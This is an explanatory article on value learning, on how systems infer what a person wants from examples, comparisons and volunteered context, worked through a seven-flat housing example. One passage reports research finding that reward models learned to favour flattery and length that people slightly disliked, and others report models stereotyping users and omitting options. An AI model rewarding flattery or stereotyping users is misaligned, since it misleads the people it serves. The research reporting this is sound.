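# Learning what a person wants from examples and the context they volunteer

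## What does it mean to learn what a person wants?

Value learning is the problem of using evidence about a person to infer what an AI system should pursue on that person's behalf. It arises whenever someone hands over all or part of a decision. A program that shortlists flats or plans journeys has to settle many small matters that its user never mentioned. To do so, it needs a preference model, which is a current estimate of what the person wants. This estimate can take the form of a score for each option, a ranking, or a set of stated preferences. Elicitation means gathering evidence for the estimate by asking the person, showing her options or inviting her to comment.

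Research on decision making and on search tools gives several reasons to think a person can't write her wishes down in full, so asking her to do that probably can't replace learning them.

### Why people cannot simply write it down

People forget a great deal of what matters to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) examined how well people can list their own objectives for decisions with real consequences. Across three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives that they later identified as personally relevant. They rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed themselves, which suggests that they were not just agreeing to trivial ones. A case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm found the same pattern.

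Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, then identified two reasons people overlook objectives that matter to them. People don't think broadly enough about the range of things that could matter, and they don't think deeply enough within the range they do consider. A student looking for a room might never think about noise, or she might think about cost but consider only the rent and forget the deposit and the heating.

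People also don't know what there is to choose from. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, argue that someone searching an unfamiliar catalogue has no settled preferences about much of it, and constructs them while learning what is possible. Their logs from 63 active users of FlatFinder, an online student housing tool they built, fit this. Users could state preferences on ten attributes. Over about three rounds of revision, the average number they stated rose from 2.39 to 3.04 in one version of the tool and from 2.23 to 3.69 in the other. Users were probably indifferent to many of the attributes they left out at first, but clearly not to all of them, or the averages would not have risen. If preferences do form during the search, no complete list of them exists at the start, and a system that learns from a person is to some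 extent doing so while she is still making up her mind.

Database designers faced the same problem decades ago. In *RABBIT* (1982), Williams and Tou described an experimental interface at Xerox that let people search by criticising example items. They conjectured that casual users do not know which words the database uses (is the car red or crimson?), do not know whether it records colour at all, and find the syntax of complex queries hard. They had no user trial to support this, and chat interfaces have since removed most of the syntax problem. The other two difficulties remain for anyone who types a request without knowing what the listings contain.

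Suppose the student knows she wants a large flat near the centre. She may still be unable to put numbers on those preferences. Value function assessment, a classical method of decision analysis, would have her answer a long series of questions like this one from Viappiani and colleagues: all else being equal, which is better, 30 square metres at 60 minutes' distance or 20 square metres at 5 minutes? In principle, the answers yield a precise model. But Viappiani and colleagues point out that in practice even professionals without special training give incomplete, erroneous and inconsistent answers, and that users in general cannot state every preference with numerical precision.

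### Seven flats and three hypotheses

Viappiani and colleagues explain their method with the example of a student who is looking for housing near her university and has seven options.

| Option | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to the university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| o2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| o3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| o4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
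| o5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| o6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| o7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

At first she mentions only price. A system that considers only price offers her o1, a furnished room 17 minutes from the university. But she also wants a place that is unfurnished and less than 10 minutes away, so her favourite is o4.

A system that doesn't know this might start with three hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/3. Under H1 she needs an unfurnished flat, under H2 she needs one within 10 minutes of the university, and under H3 she needs one that meets both conditions. ("Flat" here covers all seven options, including rooms.) Cheaper is better under all three.

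Option o4 is a safe choice whichever hypothesis is true. Under H2 and H3 it is the cheapest option that qualifies, and under H1 it ties with o3 at 600 francs. Which hypothesis is true still matters, because somebody else may rent o4 first. The best remaining option is then o3 (600 francs) under H1, o6 (700 francs) under H2 and o7 (800 francs) under H3, and a system that had recorded only that she likes o4 would have to guess among them.

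### Features and reward functions

A feature is a property of an option that may matter to the person, such as rent or distance. A system's representation is the set of features it uses to describe the options. The table above has four features, so anything else, such as street noise, cannot affect the scores the system computes.

A reward function assigns a number to every outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers the case most relevant here, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent acts on them. The reward function gives each observation a number, and one way of acting counts as better than another if its expected total is higher from some step onwards. Choosing a flat is a single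 step, so the total has one term. In value learning, the student takes the designer's place, but she cannot supply the reward function, so the system has to estimate it.

The simplest common form, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses for the movements of robots, is a weighted sum of features. For the flats it could be

R(option) = −(rent ÷ 100) + w_u × (1 if unfurnished) + w_n × (1 if within 10 minutes)

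where w_u and w_n are the weights on being unfurnished and on being near. Let a weight be 5 if the student has that need and 0 if she hasn't. Under H3, o4 then scores −6 + 5 + 5 = 4. The choice of 5 is deliberate: the rents span only 4 points from cheapest to dearest, so no saving on rent can make up for a missing requirement.

| Option | Score under H1 | Score under H2 | Score under H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
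| o1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| o2 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| o3 | −1 | −6 | −1 |
| o4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| o5 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| o6 | −7 | −2 | −2 |
| o7 | −3 | −3 | 2 |

FlatFinder works in much the same way. Its users rate the importance of each preference from 1 to 5, and the tool adds up the ratings of every preference that an option satisfies.

In the column for H3, a plain sum gives o3 half the reward, 5 points, for being unfurnished, although it is too far away. If the student would find such a flat useless, the sum needs a new feature, "unfurnished and near". Viappiani and colleagues handle preferences over combinations by adding attributes this way, and they concede that the designer has to know about the dependence in advance.

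*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that human values have a hierarchical structure, which a utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function) flattens onto a single scale of better and worse. That scale doesn't record why the person values an outcome. Suppose the student wants an unfurnished flat because she owns a bed and a desk. If she sells them, unfurnished flats should lose their 5 points, but the system can't infer that from the number alone. The objection seems right, though the weighted sum is good enough for ranking seven flats this afternoon. It becomes a poor guide once her circumstances change, or once the system has to apply what it learned to something other than flats.

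### Noisy comparisons and Bayes' rule

A comparison is a judgement that one of two options is better, and it gives direct evidence about the weights. Suppose the student would take o3, the unfurnished apartment at 14 minutes, over o6, the furnished studio at 2 minutes. If she never made mistakes, −6 + w_u would have to be greater than −7 + w_n. Being near could still be worth more to her than being unfurnished, but by less than 100 francs. That would rule out H2, where w_n is 5 and w_u is 0.

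People do make mistakes, and they make more of them when two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this. It gives the probability that a person picks option j over option k as

P(j over k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(j) − R(k)))

so that equal scores mean a coin toss and a large difference means near certainty. Under H2, o3 scores −6 and o6 scores −2, and the probability that she picks o3 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^4) = 0.018. Under H1 it is 0.998, and under H3 it is 0.731.

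The scale of the scores now matters, though it did not for the ranking. At one point per 100 francs, the model implies that a student choosing between two flats that differ only by 100 francs in rent picks the more expensive one 27% of the time. That is too often for someone who can see both rents. Tripling all the scores would cut the error rate to about 5%. With enough answers, nobody has to set the scale by hand, because the size of the fitted weights determines how noisy the person's choices are. As Stanford notes, the weighted-sum version of the model is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

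Bayes' rule turns these figures into probabilities of the hypotheses. Multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under it, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. For H1, after the student has picked o3 over o6:

(1/3 × 0.998) ÷ (1/3 × 0.998 + 1/3 × 0.018 + 1/3 × 0.731) = 0.57

The same calculation gives 0.01 for H2 and 0.42 for H3. These probabilities after the evidence are called the posterior. One answer has nearly ruled out H2, while H1 and H3 both remain plausible. If she next picks o7 over o3, accepting a price 200 francs higher for an apartment 7 minutes closer, H3 rises to 84% and H1 falls to 14%.

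Real problems have more features and a continuous range of weights, so they need more answers. Stanford's course describes a driving simulator in which a car using the learned reward drove erratically with no comparisons, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. A learner can also start with a prior over a person's whole utility function and ask only the questions with the highest value of information, as Chajewska, Koller and Parr did in 2000, according to Viappiani and colleagues.

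This method works only if one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose a different student cares only about rent. She picks o3 over o6 because it is 100 francs cheaper, then picks o3 over o7 as well. The arithmetic above now puts H1 at 96%, so the system looks for unfurnished flats at 600 francs, although o1 at 400 would have suited her best. She answered honestly and made no errors, but the list of hypotheses was too short. People leave out many objectives when they describe their own decisions, so a designer should expect the list to usually be too short.

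### Kinds of evidence, asked for and volunteered

Comparisons are one source among several. The student could supply any of these:

- She gives an example, by sending the advert for a friend's flat and asking for something like it.
- She makes a similarity judgement, for instance that o4 has more in common with o6 than with o3, which hints at the features she pays attention to.
- A critique is her reaction to an option on the screen, saying what should be different: "like this but nearer".
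- She gives a reason when she mentions that she is bringing her own bed.
- "Nothing over 700 francs" is a constraint.
- She sets a time limit if she has to sign a lease by Friday.
- A demonstration would be the record of her own search last year, advert by advert, up to the flat she took. (Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.)
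- Last year's flat alone, with no trace of how she found it, is a goal example.
- And she makes a comparison when she says that she would take o3 over o6.

Volunteered context is information that a person offers without being asked about that item. She chooses the topic, whereas a system chooses it when it asks a question, and a good deal depends on who chooses.

Asking a person what she wants can produce a misleading answer, and the error is easy to miss. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a tool that starts by asking their student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference among these, but she wants an unfurnished place and guesses that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she answers "apartment". Ralph Keeney calls this a means objective, something a person asks for because she believes it goes along with what she actually wants. The tool treats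 her answer as a real preference, and the option it ranks first changes from o4, a studio, to o3 or even o7. If she had been free to start with any feature, she could have just said "unfurnished".

That is a good argument against badly chosen questions, but a weaker one for relying on what people volunteer, since they can volunteer only what comes to mind. Silence is also hard to interpret. Viappiani and colleagues count it as an advantage of their approach that someone with no interest in the brand of a notebook computer never has to mention brands, and a weight of zero is correct for that person. But the participants of Bond and colleagues didn't mention objectives that were nearly as important to them as the ones they listed. A system that gives every unmentioned feature a weight of zero will be right about the brand and wrong about the noise, and it can't distinguish the two cases from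 silence alone.

### Where "query by example" comes from

Query by example means stating what one wants by giving one or more instances of it instead of a description. The term comes from a 1970s database language, which Zloof (1975) presented in *Query-by-Example* as a language for non-programmers. According to Zloof and de Jong, its users worked inside empty skeleton tables on the screen, as if handling the tables by hand.

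On the table of flats, a student would have typed "no" in the furnished column and got back exactly the rows that fit: o3, o4, o5 and o7. Her example was a pattern with blanks in it, and she decided which columns to fill. Today, query by example usually means submitting a complete instance and getting back whatever resembles it. *Collaboration Spheres* (2017), which applies the idea to collections of research material, recommends it because people can leave the complexity to the system instead of formulating a complex query. The system then also decides which similarities count. *Multi-Facet Blending for Faceted Query-by-Example Retrieval* (2024) lets the user make part of that decision by attaching a facet to the document she submits, an aspect in which the results should match it. Without a facet, a student who submits o4 might mean a studio, an unfurnished place, five minutes to the university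 or a rent of 600 francs.

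## What can be inferred from an example the person gives?

Suppose o6, the furnished studio two minutes from the university, has gone to another tenant, and the student asks the system for something like it. The system could measure how similar each remaining flat is to o6 and offer the most similar one. Or it could infer what kind of flat she had in mind when she named o6, and offer another of that kind. Both methods rest on assumptions that she never stated and that can easily be wrong.

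### Ranking by distance

Nearest-neighbour search returns the options at the smallest distance from the example. The system takes the difference on each feature, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

distance(option, o6) = w_r × |rent − 700| ÷ 400 + w_m × |minutes − 2| ÷ 30 + w_t × (1 if not a studio) + w_f × (1 if unfurnished)

Rents on the list span 400 francs and travel times span 30 minutes, so dividing by these ranges puts francs and minutes on the same scale. The weights measure how much a difference matters, unlike those in a reward function, which measure how much she wants something.

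| Option | Rent | Minutes | Type | Furnishing | Distance, all weights 1 | Distance, w_f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| o2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| o3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 4.65 |
| o4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 3.35 |
| o5 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 3.13 | 5.13 |
| o7 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 2.42 | 4.42 |

With equal weights, o4 is clearly the closest match. If furnishing has a weight above 1.9, o1 is closer, and a student who owns no furniture could easily weight it that heavily. The two flats have very little in common (o4 is an unfurnished studio and o1 is a furnished room 17 minutes away), so the result depends heavily on a weight she never gave.

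She can't specify the weights by naming o6, either. The distance from o6 to itself is zero whatever the weights are, so a single example fits all of them equally well. The weights have to come from somewhere else, such as the designer's judgement or a similarity measure learned from people's judgements.

Dividing by the span also makes the score sensitive to outliers. Adding a penthouse at 4,700 francs to the list would increase the span of rents from 400 to 4,300 francs, and rent would then barely affect the score. Another problem is that distance doesn't account for direction. A flat identical to o6 but 300 francs cheaper would score 0.75, the same as one 300 francs more expensive, although the student would prefer the cheaper one. Distance is a sensible measure if she wants a replacement for o6, but a poor one if o6 was only the best she had seen so far.

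### Which set did the example come from?

The alternative is to treat the example as a draw from the set of flats that would suit her. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* gives a Bayesian account of how people do this. Each hypothesis is now a set of options. H1 (unfurnished) contains o3, o4, o5 and o7, H2 (within 10 minutes) contains o4, o6 and o7, and H3 (both) contains only o4 and o7.

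The example o6 would leave only H2 standing, so take a less clear-cut case. The student offers o4 as a typical example of what she wants. All three sets contain o4, so pure logic rules nothing out. But if she picked at random among the flats that suit her, the chance of her picking o4 was 1/4 under H1, 1/3 under H2 and 1/2 under H3. In general, for n examples,

P(examples | h) = (1 ÷ size of h)^n if h contains all of them, and 0 otherwise.

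This is the size principle. Among the sets that fit the examples, the smaller ones gain probability, and they gain more with every further example. Starting from one third each, Bayes' rule gives:

| Examples | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| o4 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| o4 and o7 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

If she would take any unfurnished flat, it's a bit of a coincidence that both her examples are also close to the university. H3 would explain why they both are.

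The formula treats the two examples as independent draws, so it allows her to name the same flat twice, which she presumably wouldn't do. Ruling that out raises the probability of H3 to 0.67. The correction matters here because there are only seven flats, and it would be negligible with seven thousand.

To judge a new option, the system adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. After both examples, o6, which only H2 contains, has a 0.26 chance of suiting her, and o3 has a 0.15 chance. This averaging keeps the system from committing to H3 too early.

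Tenenbaum tested the account with a number game. Eight people saw examples of numbers that an unknown computer program accepted, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though slightly higher for 8 than for 9 and for 17 than for 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although all four examples are also even numbers. Up to 100 there are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two (counting from 2), so one example favours the powers of two by a factor of about 8, and four examples favour them by a factor of about 4,800. No simple rule fitted the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20. After seeing those, people rated numbers close to the examples as likely, and their ratings fell below 0.5 two or three steps outside the range.

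The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in these ratings. Without the size principle, the model only counts the features that a new number shares with all the examples. That version accounted for 74%, doing well after one example but badly after four. A version that always chooses the smallest fitting set accounted for 47%. In a second experiment, on learning the meanings of new words from photographs, the figures were 98%, 83% and 76%, in the same order. Although only eight people rated the numbers and the model has two adjustable parameters, the pattern is plausible. Ranking by similarity is reasonable with a single example, but it ignores information that several examples provide.

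### How did she pick the example?

This assumes that she drew her examples from the flats that suit her. Suppose instead that she walks past o4 and o7 on her way to lectures, and mentions that either would do. Both are near the university only because of her route. She is equally likely to come across them under all three hypotheses, and all three predict that she would approve of them, so the posterior stays at one third each, however many such flats she reports. This is called weak sampling, while drawing examples from the concept itself, here the flats that suit her, is called strong sampling.

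Many people probably give their favourite instead when asked for an example of what they like. If the student names her favourite of the seven, she will certainly name o4 under H2 and H3, but only half the time under H1, where it ties with o3 on rent.

| Why she named o4 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is typical of what would suit her | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| She happened to come across it | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
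| It is her favourite | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last case, H3 has no advantage over H2 at all. And if she gave o7 as her favourite while o4 was still on the market, none of the three hypotheses could explain it, so the system ought to conclude that its list is missing something. (Perhaps she needs a separate bedroom.)

A system that applies the size principle without knowing how the person chose the example will be too confident some of the time. One remedy is to ask the person, "How did you come across this one?" The system also can't safely assume that people use the principle themselves. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but that they did not follow it consistently.

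### Bayesian Sets

Three hypotheses are easy to list by hand. A catalogue with thousands of features has far too many possible sets to enumerate. In 2005, Ghahramani and Heller, in *Bayesian Sets*, proposed an algorithm that avoids listing them. It scores every item x in the collection by

score(x) = P(x | examples) ÷ P(x)

This ratio measures how much more probable the examples make the item. Without the division, items made up of common features would rank highest for every query.

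For items described by yes/no features, the procedure is short:

1. For each feature, find the share m of all items that have it.
2. Turn the share into two prior counts, α = 2m and β = 2(1 − m). (The 2 sets the strength of the prior.)
3. Take the N examples and count how many of them, k, have the feature.
4. Start each item at 1. For every feature the item has, multiply its score by 2 ÷ (2 + N) × (α + k) ÷ α. For every feature it lacks, multiply by 2 ÷ (2 + N) × (β + N − k) ÷ β.
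5. Sort the items by score.

With o4 and o7 as the examples and three features, the multipliers are as follows.

| Feature | Share of the seven flats | Share of the examples | Multiplier if the flat has it | Multiplier if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfurnished | 4/7 | 2/2 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| Within 10 minutes | 3/7 | 2/2 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Studio | 2/7 | 1/2 | 1.38 | 0.85 |

Of the flats she hasn't named, o6 ranks first with 1.15. o3 and o5 follow with 0.58, then o1 and o2 with 0.21. Being near counts for more than being unfurnished because fewer flats on the list are near, so the fact that both examples are near is stronger evidence of what she wants. The size principle put o6 ahead of o3 for the same reason.

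The algorithm thus gets its weights from the examples, which a plain distance can't do. Ghahramani and Heller illustrate this with politicians. The query "Bush, Nixon, Reagan" makes being Republican and being a US president relevant, while "Bush, Putin, Blair" points to current world leaders. However, the algorithm treats features as independent, so, like the plain weighted sum, it gives o6 full credit for its location even if a furnished flat is useless to her.

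The method is very fast because the logarithm of the score is a weighted sum, so a computer can score the whole collection in one matrix multiplication. On an encyclopedia of 30,991 articles and 15,276 words, a query took about a second on a laptop of the time. The same approach works for pictures. In *A Simple Bayesian Framework for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Heller and Ghahramani start from a word such as "penguins", collect labelled images that match it, and rank unlabelled images by how well their colours and textures fit that set.

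Ghahramani and Heller showed 30 people the output of Bayesian Sets for six queries next to that of Google Sets, a Google tool that completed lists from a few examples. Between 81.5% and 96.7% preferred Bayesian Sets, depending on the query. Given *Gone with the Wind* and *Casablanca*, Bayesian Sets returned mostly classic romances, while the Google Sets list included *Ernest Saves Christmas*. The comparison is only suggestive, since there were only six queries and the two systems searched different data. The participants also had no real need for the lists and only judged which one looked better.

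For another query, *Cutthroat Island* and *Last Action Hero*, the algorithm returned many action films that had flopped, as both examples had. The only features it had for a film were which viewers had rated it above three stars. Someone who named those two films might have wanted pirate films or Arnold Schwarzenegger films, but would have got flops instead.

### Examples of what she does not want

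A rejected example can be more informative than an accepted one. If the student gives o4 as typical and then says that o3 won't do, H1 is ruled out, because it contains o3. H2 rises to 0.40 and H3 to 0.60. A second positive example had lowered H1 only to 0.15.

That is too strict if she might have rejected o3 by mistake, or for a reason outside the three hypotheses, such as an ugly photograph. If one verdict in ten is unreliable in this way, H1 keeps a probability of 0.03, and later verdicts can raise it.

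In information retrieval, a loop built on such verdicts is called relevance feedback. The system shows some results, the user marks each as relevant or not, and the system searches again with the marks as additional examples. Relevance feedback also works for distances. Suppose the student is still looking for a replacement for o6, and she marks o1 as relevant and o4 as not. If the other weights are 1, her marks imply that the weight on furnishing is above 1.9, which o6 alone could not have shown. A mark doesn't tell the system which feature she was reacting to, though, so it may take several marks to provide as much information as one remark like "it has to be furnished".

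### Language models with a few examples

A language model can read the examples as plain text in its prompt, so nobody has to choose the features beforehand. If an advert mentions a noisy street, the model has that information, but this doesn't guarantee that it will draw the right conclusions from a handful of examples.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a flight recommendation task simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answer. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which one the user had chosen. The users were 624 simulated travellers. For each feature, a traveller had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. After each round, they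 tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights. They compared the model with an exact Bayesian calculation that started with all 624 travellers equally likely, and with people who played the assistant for 48 of the travellers.

| Assistant | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
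| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned almost nothing after the first choice. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help Gemma 2 9B, and neither did telling it to reason step by step. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one may well do better. The people's scores also show the task isn't easy.

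Part of the difficulty is using the evidence rather than extracting it. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5 and then calculated the best flight from those ratings outside the model, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. When they put the Bayesian calculation's estimate of the user's preferences into the prompt, the model's direct recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. So it may often be better to have a language model write down its estimates and let ordinary code do the ranking, although this did not help the small Qwen model they also tried.

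Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, produced larger gains. Training Gemma on the users' true choices raised its accuracy after five rounds to 61%. Training it on the Bayesian calculation's recommendations raised it to 76%, even though many of these were wrong in the early rounds. Nobody could have known the right answer in round one, but a model that imitates careful guesses can learn how much confidence the evidence supports. The skill partly carried over to a simulated web shop with real products, where Gemma improved from 54% to 73% without any training on shopping.

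In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared these fine-tuned models. The Gemma trained on the Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time. When the first model disagreed, it tended to pick the calculation's second choice, which is a less serious mistake. The researchers also used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations, and found that the model trained on true choices carried more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Transplanting the other model's internal estimates into it closed only part of the gap. This is consistent with Gemma not using the preferences when they were in its prompt.

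Other systems turn a person's past behaviour into a written description and work from that. *FaST* (2025) has a language model read a set of choices and propose general features that distinguish them, which helps when there is too little data to learn features from scratch. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers someone's writing preferences from texts she has written herself. To check an inferred preference, a second language model compares it with the true one and picks a grade from "not at all similar" to "extremely similar". A good grade shows that the two descriptions are similar, which is weaker evidence than the user liking what the system writes for her. *POPI* (2025) states an assumption behind much of this work, that a user's preferences are fairly stable and don't depend on her next request. Under that assumption, a system can infer preferences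 once and reuse them, but it would keep looking for unfurnished flats after the student had sold her bed.

### What models wrongly generalise from

Price is the simplest case. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models without the special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption can be hard to notice because it is often right. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the flight task with the choices of 500 real people, the models without the training did well from the first round and then failed to improve, apparently because most people do prefer cheaper flights. The assumption fails people with unusual preferences. A housing assistant that assumed this would keep offering o1 to a student who had already turned it down twice.

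Stereotypes can also lead models to misjudge what a person wants. The benchmark *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can work out preferences that users reveal only indirectly, in long chat histories. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a common stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for preferences that went against the stereotype. The models were evidently filling gaps with what is typical of people like the user. They also confused other people's preferences with the user's. They identified the user's own preferences 42.1% of the time, but were right only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell the two apart. If the student mentions that her sister would love a balcony, a model may well start showing the student places with balconies. Models with strong reasoning did best, so some of these errors may become less common as models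 improve.

Personalisation can also narrow what a person sees. In tests across several model families, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving a model a user profile or stored memories made it leave useful options out of its answers, and that personalisation amplified social stereotypes. These omissions tend to persist, because someone looking for a flat can't react to one the system never shows her.

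The remaining problem, which affects every method in this section, is that a system can attribute a person's choice to a feature that is only correlated with the one they care about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) call this causal misidentification in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Among the seven flats, the unfurnished ones cost 663 francs on average and the furnished ones 533. The student's two examples, o4 and o7, average 700 francs, against 607 for the whole list. A system that looks for what her examples have in common could conclude that she likes expensive flats, when she is paying more only because unfurnished flats near the university cost more.

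More data doesn't necessarily fix this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly superficial features such as length and flattery predicted preferences, both in people and in models trained on large collections of human comparisons between chatbot answers. The correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models had learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The paper proposes adding artificial pairs of answers to the training data to penalise the superficial feature. For the student, the equivalent would be two adverts that are identical except for the rent. She would choose the cheaper one, which would rule out the theory that she likes expensive flats.

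## How is similarity between options, and between people, learned and used?

One example isn't enough to determine how much each feature should count when measuring the distance between flats, but the student could supply the weights indirectly by saying which flats seem similar to her. A housing service that knows what a hundred other students wanted can also look for those who resemble her and use their preferences to guess what she hasn't mentioned.

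### Which two of these three are most alike?

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) learn a similarity measure for robot movements. Suppose a home robot carries coffee to the table. Some days its owner wants it to keep the cup low so that her favourite mug survives a slip, and other days she wants it to stay well clear of a steaming meal in its way. Her reward function changes from day to day, but the features behind it, such as height above the table and distance from her laptop, stay the same. Bobu and colleagues therefore learn the features first, using questions that don't depend on what she wants that day.

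Each question shows a person three movements and asks which two are most similar, so the person doesn't have to name any features. The comparison is relative because people are better at relative judgements than at deciding whether two things count as similar.

A neural network φ turns each movement into a short list of numbers, which is its position in the representation. The distance d between two movements is the squared distance between their positions. If the person picks a and b as the similar pair and leaves out c, the triplet loss for her answer is

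loss = max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α, 0) + max(d(a, b) − d(b, c) + α, 0)

Training adjusts the network to reduce this number, which reaches zero once a and b are closer to each other than either is to c, by at least the margin α.

Suppose the student compares o3, o4 and o6 and says that o4 and o6 are the most alike. To keep the arithmetic short, let the representation be two numbers, p × minutes ÷ 30 and q × (1 if unfurnished), and let the margin be 0.5. Training can change p and q, which both start at 1.

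| | p = 1, q = 1 | p = 3, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d(o4, o6) | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| d(o4, o3) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| d(o6, o3) | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| First part of the loss | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| Second part of the loss | 0.35 | 0 |
| Loss | 1.77 | 0.03 |

At first, o4 is very close to o3 because both are unfurnished. Tripling the travel-time scale and halving the furnishing scale brings o4 and o6 close together and reduces the loss to almost zero.

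One answer isn't enough to tell which feature she had in mind. o4 and o6 are both studios, so she may have been thinking of type rather than distance. Asking her to pick a pair from o3, o4 and o7 would help separate the two. All three are unfurnished, but o4 and o7 are both near, while o3 and o7 are both apartments, so her choice would suggest which feature counts for more.

Her answers also don't show whether she likes or dislikes a feature. Someone who wants to live as far from campus as possible could give exactly the same answers. To find out which it is, Bobu and colleagues ask for ordinary comparisons and fit a reward function to them with the Bradley–Terry model, using the learned positions as input. The system then doesn't have to learn which features matter from the same comparisons it uses to learn how much they matter.

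### How well it worked for robots

Bobu and colleagues first tried this on simulated people, whose features they knew exactly. One environment was a grid of 25 squares with a laptop and two obstacles. The other was a robot arm at a table. Each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cared about only four things: height above the table, whether the cup was upright, distance from the laptop and distance from a human. They trained representations on 100 to 1,000 similarity questions.

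For contrast, they trained other representations on the same number of comparisons, drawn from 1, 10 or 50 simulated people. They also included an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct movements without human input, and a network with random weights. They tested how well a simple linear formula could recover the four features from each representation, and how well each representation supported learning the reward functions of 20 new simulated people.

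With 1,000 questions, the similarity-based representation did best on both tests in both environments. With only 100, it predicted preferences for the robot arm no better than a random representation did. Surprisingly, the random representation often beat those learned from comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the comparison-based representations had picked up features that merely correlated with what the simulated people wanted, and that starting from misleading features is worse than starting from random ones.

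Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 comparisons about a simpler version of the robot arm with two features, the distances from the table and from the laptop. The representation trained on everyone's similarity answers recovered the two features about twice as well as a random representation. It also predicted preferences better (p = 0.025), but the gain was much smaller than in the simulations. The representation worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers were left out of the training, so a new user might not need to answer any similarity questions.

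The study had some practical problems. The screen showed a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions, and people's judgements changed with the viewpoint. The participants were young, and most had a technical background. More seriously, the experimenters had described both features to them beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can apply features they have just heard about, which is easier than revealing ones they had never put into words. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a study with people who already live with a robot.

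Some participants also struggled when both features changed at once, and some questions took them longer than others. The example of the flats shows why. Suppose the student needs a place that is both unfurnished and near. o4 matches o3 in furnishing and o6 in location. If she pairs o4 with o6, training reduces the effect of furnishing, and if she pairs it with o3, training reduces the effect of distance. Either way, the system discounts something she needs. Triplets that differ in one feature at a time would avoid this, but designing them requires already knowing the features. As a compromise, Bobu and colleagues propose choosing each new batch of questions using the current estimate of what matters.

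*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to video, and counts a robot's representation as aligned with a person's to the extent that the same videos are more alike in both. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) returns to paired comparisons but lets people answer that two situations are equivalent, in which case training pulls the two scores together. That option would suit a student who doesn't care whether her walk takes two minutes or five, because her answer would be noise if she had to pick one.

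### Does it help if the similarity measure is human-like?

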